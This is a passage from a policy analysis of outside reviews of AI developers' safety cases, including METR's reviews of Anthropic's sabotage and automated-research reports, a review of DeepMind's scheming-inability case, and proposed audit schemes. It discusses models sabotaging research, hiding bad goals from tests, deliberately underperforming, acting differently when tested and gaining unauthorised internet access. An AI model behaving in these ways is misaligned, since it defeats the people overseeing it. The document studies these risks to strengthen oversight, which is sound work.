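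| Redirected purpose | OIRA, 2025 | Reviews continue but answer a different question | The new instructions, if the government publishes them |
| Exemption | EU Omnibus I, 2025 | Nobody reviews a full analysis | Only whatever evidence the government chooses to publish |
| Threat to the reviewer | Britain, 2026 | Reviews continue, but the reviewer has a reason to be careful | Whether verdicts become softer |

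The ozone decision is the closest to an open override, because the president announced it himself and OIRA published its reasons. It also shows that a decision made openly can still be unlawful or unwise.

Governments have a strong claim to be able to overrule reviewers. Voters can remove a president or a minister but not the members of a review body, and an impact analysis can't settle how much a country should spend to protect foreign workers or prevent asthma attacks. These are poor reasons to avoid review, however, because voters can judge a decision better if they know what the reviewer said. The claim is also weaker for the European Commission, because voters do not choose its members directly.

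Reviewers tend to give too little weight to the case for speed. A slow review can leave people exposed to a danger, as happened with the silica rule, or make companies pay to follow a rule that is about to disappear. In September 2026 the British government told ministers to stop holding unnecessary consultations, which it called a "comfort blanket" (Cabinet Office, *‘Box-ticking’ consultations scrapped to speed up delivery*, 2026). Some consultations surely add little. But usually only part of a decision is urgent. A government can act at once with a temporary measure and have the permanent one reviewed in the meantime, much as the EU could have done with its sustainability rules.

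Of the four failures, a change of purpose may be the hardest to spot from statistics. OIRA's coverage grew in 2025 and its reviews of repeals were due to become faster. Both changes would look like progress on most measures of a review body's performance. The effect of a threat is also hard to see. A frightened reviewer would more likely pass a few doubtful analyses than stop complaining altogether, so Gibson's criticism in November suggests only that the British committee has not been frightened into silence. Independent graders could test for this effect by re-marking some of the committee's opinions from before and after March 2026 without knowing the dates.

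These cases suggest that an AI review board can accept being overruled if the developer publishes the board's objections and names the executive who decided to release the model anyway. The board should worry more about a developer that can declare a release too urgent to review, rewrite the board's instructions, or end its funding after a critical report. A contract could limit all three by fixing the board's term and budget and requiring a full review within weeks of any emergency release.

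## The first outside reviews of AI developers' safety cases

METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models, has the longest record of checking an AI developer's safety arguments from the outside. Since 2025 it has reviewed a series of risk reports by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In early 2026 a separate team reviewed a Google DeepMind safety case with very little help from the company. These reviews show how much a reviewer gains from a developer's cooperation, and how much control over publication the developer keeps in return.

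### The pilot review of 2025

Anthropic's first report of this kind was about sabotage, meaning harmful actions that an AI system takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. They wrote the report as practice for duties that Anthropic might later take on under its safety framework. Both models were already in use, so the review came too late to affect their release.

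Anthropic considered nine routes to catastrophe, such as a model interfering with safety research or with the training data of its successors. It also claimed more generally that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across conversations.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how the review worked. Anthropic shared a draft on 20 August, and METR finished ten weeks later. METR read a draft review by one of Anthropic's own teams and the full report, including the passages that Anthropic planned to hide from the public. It could also question Anthropic staff in a shared online channel.

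Besides reviewing what Anthropic chose to put in the report, METR sent the company a list of assumptions and asked it to confirm or deny each one in writing. For example, METR asked whether anyone had trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous ability, and whether Anthropic had any other essential information that it had not shared. METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had spoken to only one by the time it finished. That employee's account did not substantially conflict with the answers, but one interview is a weak check on them.

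The list led to the review's clearest result. Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, the notes a model produces while working on a problem. Such pressure matters because a model that is penalized for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out, which makes the notes poor evidence of what it intends. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR could not have found this mistake by reading the draft, because Anthropic did not know about it until METR asked.

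An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published version lists nine minor and three significant ones. Anthropic dealt with more issues than the difference between these counts, because some of the issues in the published version were new.

The three remaining significant issues were about how much the evidence could prove. METR thought that a model might have bad goals without writing about them, and that it might behave better because it recognised a test. METR also thought that Anthropic had not explained how hard some kinds of sabotage would be. It still agreed that the risk was low, largely because Opus 4 had limited abilities.

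Anthropic also asked METR to publicly assess its redactions. METR found them small and reasonable, and persuaded the company to summarise some of the redacted information about how the models differed. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power behind each model.

### Two reviews in spring 2026

The next review was much faster. Anthropic shared its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026, and METR submitted its finished review to the company three weeks later. METR (2026) published it on 12 March.

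During those weeks METR asked for more information on over two dozen points and sent Anthropic a draft of its review. Anthropic revised the report, and METR then removed two significant and six minor issues from its review. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic had not said clearly which abilities a model would need for sabotage. METR published its reviews of both versions of the report, so readers can see which criticisms it dropped.

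METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. But METR was uncertain about one of the four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. METR knew of several cases of bad behaviour, some of which Anthropic's assessment had missed, and thought there might be others. It said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is reassurance that a board reviewing a model before release will not have.

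Some of METR's judgements depend on private messages that readers cannot check. In one case, Anthropic told METR that an experiment had methodological problems and had probably made the model look more capable than it was. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected faults.

METR's other main objection was to how Anthropic had ruled out dangerous abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and reported that none of them thought Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But at first, three had said this was likely and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had misunderstood the question or changed their minds. It did not contact the employees whose first answers suggested less risk.

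The survey was also the main evidence in the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. That section covers the risk that AI could take over scientific research, including research on AI, and speed up dangerous advances. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines the survey more closely, because METR had obtained the questions by then.

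The lowest probability an employee could choose was "unlikely", defined as less than 50%. All 16 employees could have thought there was a 40% chance, and the survey would have recorded no sign of danger. Employees could also see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached a danger threshold. METR found that one of the five employees Anthropic had contacted never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had been wrong to report that no participant thought the model met the threshold.

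METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish this. METR relied partly on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. If METR had had only the evidence in the original report, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

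Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee rates how well a department has made its case, so it would probably have failed a document like this. METR's summary table instead records that METR agrees with the conclusion. Readers who saw only that agreement would miss the review's most important finding.

METR sent Anthropic two final versions of the review on 27 April, about seven weeks after starting. It wrote one for the report as it stood and the other on the assumption that Anthropic would correct its account of the survey. In one version of its 8 May announcement, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to make such changes in the public report, and in another it recommended that readers use the original review.

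Anthropic had the right to veto both spring reviews but did not use it. METR did reword one minor point about Opus 4.6 to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. A veto would have been awkward for Anthropic, because METR was free to say publicly that a review was under way. METR still wanted later agreements to let the company remove sensitive information but not block a review.

### The reviews of the August 2026 report

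METR's next two reviews covered different sections of the same Anthropic report and had very different levels of access.

For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic again had a veto and made no redactions. The reviewers made minor changes after feedback from the company but kept their conclusions.

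The review of the section on automated research was part of a much larger study. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the study from 12 August to 29 October, or roughly six months of one person's work. The staff interviewed about 15 company employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power and staffing. But METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

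METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement is more serious than those in the earlier reviews because it is about whether Anthropic had passed a limit it had set for itself.

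METR could also compare Anthropic's public report with the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how they differed. In the public report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was not false, but it left out most of Anthropic's uncertainty.

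METR's greater access came with much heavier redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

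METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Without the missing evidence, readers have little basis for deciding which figure is right. In the pilot, by contrast, METR thought the public would have learned little more about safety from the redacted passages.

The review of the July models appeared in November, almost four months later. By then METR had published evaluations of two later releases, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. For the Mythos evaluation, METR (2026) had ten working days of access to the model, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. A short evaluation like this can come out before a release, but it can't examine a company's whole argument the way the slower reviews do.

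Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from the company's management and helps choose its directors, also had the power to request a review of the August report. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the Trust had not done so when the report came out.

### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues then reviewed the case as outsiders in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

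Six people worked on the review for about a day a week over three months, about four person-months in total. Their backgrounds were in safety engineering, AI governance and AI testing, and some had never worked on a safety case before. DeepMind explained what it meant by its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise, the team had to rely on public documents.

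DeepMind's argument has a simple structure:

1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need to be as good as the most skilled humans at avoiding detection, and would also need a basic understanding of its own situation.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

If the first two steps are true, the third follows. Barrett and colleagues praised DeepMind for stating the argument clearly and making its tests public, which let them examine each step. They looked for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine a claim if left unanswered. Two members of the team each checked one branch of the argument and then criticised the other's work.

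For the first step, DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so a model would have to be as skilled as they are to succeed. It described its evidence as threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees. They thought the papers DeepMind cited on a model's understanding of its situation supported a weaker claim than the one DeepMind made.

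Barrett and colleagues also looked for real cases of severe harm that required no special skill at avoiding detection. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost Britain alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after a software error sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

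Both examples were accidents, and DeepMind could reply that its claim was about deliberate sabotage. Knight Capital's loss was also below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for a severe loss. But the CrowdStrike failure shows that ordinary controls can miss a single change that causes enormous damage, so DeepMind needed to give evidence that its own controls were better.

The second step depends on tests that Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly failed. Barrett and colleagues asked how much more likely those failures would be if the model lacked the tested abilities than if it had them. They found moderate support for the narrow claims that the model did not reliably show the abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the broad claims that it lacked them in real use.

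An example with invented numbers shows how the same test can support a narrow claim more strongly than a broad one. Suppose a reader is 80% sure of each claim before the test, and that a model would fail the test 95% of the time if either claim were true. The narrow claim is that the model cannot do the tasks in the test. A model that could do them would rarely fail, perhaps 10% of the time, so a failure raises the reader's confidence in this claim to 97%. The broad claim is that the model lacks the ability in real use. A model that had the ability might still fail half the time, because the test is unlike real work or the model lacks its usual tools, so a failure raises the reader's confidence in this claim to only 88%.

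Barrett and colleagues did not publish such numbers because they considered the probabilities too subjective and the tests too closely related. They found the exercise a useful discipline, although its results were not directly useful.

Several other defeaters came from missing definitions. DeepMind did not say how much harm counted as severe, so the reviewers had to define it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident. DeepMind said the safety case covered internal use, but not whether this meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google's about 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether the "model" included any tools or long-term memory that staff might connect to it.

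DeepMind didn't explain when the safety case would expire. This matters because some of the abilities that would undermine the case also make a product more useful, so the company has commercial reasons to develop them.

DeepMind had listed some defeaters itself and still expected its argument to hold in the near future. The reviewers objected that DeepMind had not estimated the remaining risks or explained why they were acceptable.

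The team then wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case is not good enough:

- **The tests:** DeepMind had not ruled out that the model had deliberately performed badly, its tests of situational awareness were narrow, and several of its tests of avoiding detection were less independent than their number suggested.
- **Human oversight:** AI systems differ from employees because they work faster, produce more than people can check, and can make the same mistake in many places at once. The people overseeing them can also become tired or too trusting.
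- **The developer's own procedures:** DeepMind had tested the finished model but had not shown that it had developed and managed the model safely.

Other safety engineers, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), make a similar point about AI safety cases in general in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They argue that an aeroplane is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in testing. They warn that a document written only to justify a release can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made.

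Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether DeepMind had used its safety case to decide whether to release Gemini 2.5 or had published it only as research. They judged it by the standards for a release decision. If DeepMind meant it only as research, some of their criticisms are too harsh, because a research paper does not have to cover every hazard. But DeepMind could have prevented this uncertainty by stating the document's purpose.

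The reviewers also set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's bias towards its own work. Reviewers who do this will find faults in almost any safety case, so the number found here is not a good measure of this one's quality. The reviewers say that the gaps reflect the current state of the field and are not unique to DeepMind.

The lack of contact also wasted time. The team had to work out for itself how the system might cause harm and how it fitted into the company. Barrett and colleagues write that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked DeepMind for the missing information, much as Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee does with its initial review notices.

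### The reviews compared

The table covers the five fullest reviews.

| Review | Access | Time | Verdict | Control over publication | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on the pilot report, October 2025 | Full report, written answers, one interview | Ten weeks | Risk is low | Anthropic checked the review and changed nothing | Anthropic corrected an answer about training and revised the report |
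| METR on Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Full report and answers to over two dozen requests | Three weeks to final draft | Risk is very low but not negligible; some claims are weak | Anthropic had a veto; METR reworded one point | Anthropic revised the report; METR removed two significant and six minor issues |
| METR on automated research, May 2026 | Private evidence, including the survey questions | Seven weeks to final draft | Risk is very low, but Anthropic's evidence is inadequate | Anthropic had a veto; no redactions | METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey |
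| METR on automated research, November 2026 | Private report, internal data and about 15 interviews | Eleven weeks, as part of a wider study | Risk was low, but models may have crossed an early warning threshold | Anthropic could redact non-public information | Revealed that the private report was less certain than the public one |
| Barrett and colleagues on DeepMind, April 2026 | Public documents and brief contact | Three months, part-time | Important gaps; no verdict on the overall risk | DeepMind could comment on a draft | No reported change to the safety case |

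The reviewers with private access found factual errors, such as those in Anthropic's first answer about training and its account of the survey. Barrett and colleagues mostly found gaps in the argument and missing definitions, which anyone with the right skills can look for in a published safety case. By analogy with other fields, a developer that wants both kinds of criticism could publish its safety case and let a smaller group see the evidence behind it.

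### Reviewers inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic went further and brought reviewers into its offices. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announces that a team from METR has access similar to an employee's, and compares the team to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. The company says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some information would help criminals or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the information and report their conclusions.

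The six members of METR's team use Anthropic's equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic can no longer veto METR's reports. The company can still require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

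The main argument for this arrangement is that a reviewer who sees only a finished model arrives too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model could cause harm inside the company long before release. The risk also depends on how the company monitors the model and responds to warning signs, which outsiders can't learn from testing the model alone. Apollo Research has an interest in this argument because it was becoming an embedded evaluator itself, but METR's reviews support the point, since some of their most important information came from internal records and private answers.

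A reviewer who works inside a company may also become less independent. SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that the company cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accounting, where auditors must stay out of audits if they have close personal ties to the people they are checking.

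Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the new terms. The loss of the veto addresses part of the criticism, but a company that grants access voluntarily can usually end it. Money is less of a concern. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it free use of their models. It still needs their permission to do the work.

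OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. In November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it announced agreements with four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

If a developer releases a new model every two or three months, a report published three months late may describe a model that few people still use. The assessors could limit this problem by announcing when they have finished a report, even if they cannot publish it yet.

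METR has also written its own risk assessment instead of reviewing a developer's. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and information about how they used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, obtained approval for the non-public details it wanted to disclose, and published a joint report. It designed the exercise to be repeated at regular intervals, whether or not a company is about to release a model. A reviewer who works this way is less likely to miss a danger that the developer left out of its own assessment.

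### OpenAI's own safety cases

OpenAI has also started to use safety cases in its own decisions. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes them as safety arguments based on evidence. The company now requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. The change followed an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access, after which OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

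Reviewing a model before staff use it is better than reviewing only releases, because the incident involved a model that had not reached the public. It also gives OpenAI a chance to reconsider before many employees depend on the model. But a company that reviews its own safety case has the same conflict of interest as a ministry that checks its own impact analysis. Outside assessors could help most if they saw each safety case before the decision and OpenAI later published their objections. They could also tell whether the company had used the case, which Barrett and colleagues could not do at DeepMind.

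### What a few favourable reviews can show

In the pilot and the two spring reviews, METR rated how much it agreed with each of Anthropic's main claims. The counts below come from the final version of each review.

| Review | Claims rated | Agree | Mostly agree | Uncertain | Claims with significant faults in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot report | 16 | 14 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6 report | 15 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
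| Automated research section, February report | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

METR fully or mostly agreed with 34 of the 36 claims and rejected none. But it found significant faults in the reasoning for 13 of them, and the share of claims with such faults rose from about a fifth in the pilot to three-fifths in the third review. The arguments may have become harder to make as the models improved, or METR may have become stricter. The reports also covered different subjects, and METR itself chose which claims to rate in the third review.

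The agreement on overall risk is weak evidence about METR's standards, because the models probably were low-risk. If 95% of the models companies submit for review are safe enough, a careful reviewer and one who approves everything would give the same verdicts on four models about 81% of the time. METR's four reviews of overall risk in the table all reached the same basic conclusion, as either reviewer's probably would have.

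The details of the reviews are better evidence that METR does not approve everything. METR corrected facts, was willing to call Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and said what it would probably have concluded without outside information. But no public evidence shows that any of these reviews delayed or stopped a release, so nobody knows how Anthropic would respond if METR decided that a model was too dangerous. Almost all the evidence also comes from one reviewer and one developer that chose to cooperate. A company with more to hide might refuse access or answer less honestly.

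Developers and reviewers could test how well reviews catch errors without waiting for a dangerous model. With the reviewer's consent, a separate team could put ten known errors into a draft risk report, including some that can be found only by checking internal records. If the reviewer found nine, its agreement with the next report would be much stronger evidence that the report was sound than if it had found three.

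## Proposed review schemes for AI, tested against the record

METR could review Anthropic's risk reports only because Anthropic let it. Anyone designing a scheme for reviewing AI safety cases has to decide how much of the review should depend on the developer's consent. Under current laws, most of it does.

### What the law requires

The EU comes closest to compulsory outside review. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. A signatory with one of the most capable models must send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks, normally by the time the model goes on sale. It must also have independent outsiders test the model, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or the company has searched for qualified testers and found none.

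The developer chooses and pays these testers. They examine the model, not the developer's whole argument, and they cannot block anything. The AI Office has had enforcement powers since August 2026, including the power to restrict or recall a model. The public may see only a summary of the report. The exemption for similar models needs scrutiny because the developer is the first to judge whether its own model qualifies, much as the European Commission decides which of its own proposals are "targeted initiatives".

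California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not require an outside reviewer. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a report with each new model summarising their risk assessments and any outside involvement. They must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation but cannot stop it from releasing a model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator.

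A developer in either state can therefore comply fully with a weak framework. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) makes this criticism of the state laws in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, its August 2026 plan for federal oversight.

### Federal vetting without a published standard

The US federal government began vetting AI models in 2026, and its scheme had a difficult start. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that in May the White House invited the heads of five technology companies to watch President Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity, then dropped the draft after some last-minute phone calls. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its wider release. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026),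 an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

Trump signed a version with a 30-day limit on 2 June. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are powerful enough to be covered, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers can then choose to give the government early access. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance.

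Ten days later the government forced a model offline by other means. *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on a Tuesday and that it was unavailable by Friday, after a private letter from the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to it. Another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had not taken part in the earlier evaluations. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a paper for the think tank Third Way, reports that the government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why or describing what had changed.

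Sexton asks whether OpenAI, which had a model of similar ability, would have received the same treatment. Different treatment would not prove bias, since the warning concerned only Anthropic's model and a serious flaw could justify acting within days. But nobody outside government can test whether bias or a flaw explains the decision without knowing the standard. In *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, Bailey (2026) complained of "no clear standard, public explanation, or predictable process". In August, ARI wrote that the administration was regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria".

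The White House declared its voluntary testing framework final on 3 August but did not release the document, the measures it would use or the start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Two days later, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) described an exemption that would reduce the coverage rate.

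Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had seen the White House framework for testing AI models, while developers of open models had largely been left out. If the framework favours the companies that helped to shape it, smaller rivals without access to the text can't identify which provisions do so. Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

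A lawsuit under the freedom of information law then produced 132 pages of records. The commentator Gary Marcus received a copy and judged in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that the records revealed very little. The administration later declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement it made in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

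There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A published test of hacking ability could help attackers, and developers could train their models to do well on it. Neither reason applies to the deadlines, the kinds of harm that count, the name of the official who decides or the number of models held back. OIRA publishes most of the equivalent information about its own reviews, including a list of the rules it is holding.

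Another weakness is that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no outsider to catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money, check the assessments while cleared agencies keep the final decision.

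The government also has a specialist testing centre in the Commerce Department, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The AP story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), also reports that the centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

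Some people think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. OIRA's history gives this argument some support, as agencies take its comments seriously because it speaks for the president. But the history also gives reason to worry, because if a testing centre publishes nothing, the White House could overrule it without anyone noticing. When the ozone rule was stopped, the public at least learned who had stopped it and why.

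The arrangements may change again soon. In October a new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to report incidents and began work on a 120-day timetable, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The timetable would end in about February 2027.

### Five proposals

The most modest proposal is for outsiders to check only whether a company follows its own safety framework. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) describe three versions in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. In the simplest, an accounting firm reads documents about how the company is organised, and the company announces only that a review took place. In the most thorough, an accounting firm and technical experts also interview staff and examine the company's systems every year, and the company delays certain actions until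 it complies in key areas.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors also judge whether the company's practices are good enough. It grades each audit at one of four assurance levels, according to how much the auditor had to take on trust. The first level matches the best current practice. The paper recommends the second, which requires more private information and a wider look at the company, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

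*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies, authorised and supervised by government, compete to certify AI developers. Developers could choose whether to join. Those that met a higher standard of care would gain protection from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse their models.

ARI prefers government examiners who watch each large developer continuously, as the Federal Reserve does with the biggest banks. Private verifiers could help later, once the government had certified that enough good ones existed. Sexton would require vetting before release, by either the federal testing centre or licensed private verifiers.

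| Scheme | Who appoints and pays | When the reviewer looks | What it can block | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance review (Homewood and colleagues) | The developer | When the developer asks, or yearly | Nothing, or certain actions until the developer complies | An acknowledgement, an overall result or a summary |
| Graded audit (Brundage and colleagues) | Usually the developer, on standard terms | At intervals and after major changes | Nothing directly | A standard report, possibly redacted |
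| Private overseer (Ball) | The developer chooses an authorised body and presumably pays it | While the developer is a member | Certification, and the legal protection that comes with it | Presumably who is certified |
| Standing examiners (ARI) | Government; any private verifiers get developers' fees through a public fund | Continuously, including models used only inside the company | Development, internal use or release, for 72 hours unless the government goes to court | Safety frameworks, test results for released models and a yearly overview |
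| Compulsory vetting (Sexton) | Government, or private verifiers whom developers pay | Before release, and again afterwards | Release | As much of the evaluation as is practical |
| US federal vetting in 2026 | Government | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Nothing under the order, though officials used export controls | Almost nothing |

The compliance review has the narrowest aim, and it would struggle with the frameworks that companies actually write. If a developer says only that it "may consider" a pause, a reviewer cannot fail it for not pausing, and Stelling and colleagues found many phrases of that kind. Homewood and colleagues suggest turning the framework into a list of specific controls and checking each one. That should help, since American agencies did better on the factors that Congress had listed for them, but it could not correct thresholds that were wrong.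 ARI treats whether the thresholds are right as a matter of public policy and would never let a private verifier decide it.

Grading audits by depth would show how hard the reviewer looked, which pass rates don't. METR's agreement with Anthropic meant different things in different reviews because METR had seen different amounts of evidence. Readers could see this at a glance from an assurance level, but not how good the auditor was, so Brundage and colleagues also propose a body to audit the auditors. Their many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which might expect to do some of the auditing but also have the most experience of it.

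Ball's competing overseers could try different methods, which a centralised government reviewer could not do as easily. But a developer would have reason to join whichever body was cheapest or most lenient, and Ball includes safeguards because he expects this pressure. The developers most in need of oversight could also stay out and accept the risk of lawsuits. For those that join, the reward of legal protection removes part of their reason to prevent harm to people who are not their customers, where their commercial incentives are already weakest. ARI would not give developers legal protection for passing an examination.

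Most of the schemes would let developers pay reviewers in some form. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for an independent clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators, and objects that safety claims still rest on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies have chosen. ARI would send the fees through a fund run by the regulator, rotate the examiners, restrict job moves between examiners and developers, and cap the share of a verifier's revenue from any one developer.

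The cap will be hard to set while there are so few developers. If the law covered five developers, a verifier that worked only for them would earn at least 20% of its revenue from one of them. A 10% cap would exclude every specialist and leave the work to large accounting and consulting firms. The fund seems more useful. The regulator would pay reviewers and, in ARI's last phase, partly assign them, so a developer would have less power over them.

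Publicly funded reviewers are also at risk. British ministers considered abolishing the Regulatory Policy Committee, and America's testing centre lost two directors in 2026. Ball and Sexton both worry about giving the executive branch sole control over releases, and the treatment of Fable 5 shows why. In response, ARI proposes limiting the government's emergency powers. An emergency order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

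ARI is less careful about ordinary disagreements. If the examiner and developer dispute whether a safeguard is adequate, ARI would halt further development or deployment until they resolve the dispute, and it describes no deadline. OIRA had a 90-day deadline and still held the silica rule for 921 days. An examiner that did not reach a decision could stop a model for just as long without having to defend an emergency order in court.

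Compulsory vetting would also need far more staff. A reviewer that falls slightly behind soon has a long queue, and a developer loses sales each week it must wait for clearance. Sexton accepts that the Food and Drug Administration can take years over some decisions, and he wants a time limit on any decision to block a model. He also wants at least $100 million a year for the testing centre, whose current budget he puts at $15 million, a higher figure than the Associated Press gives.

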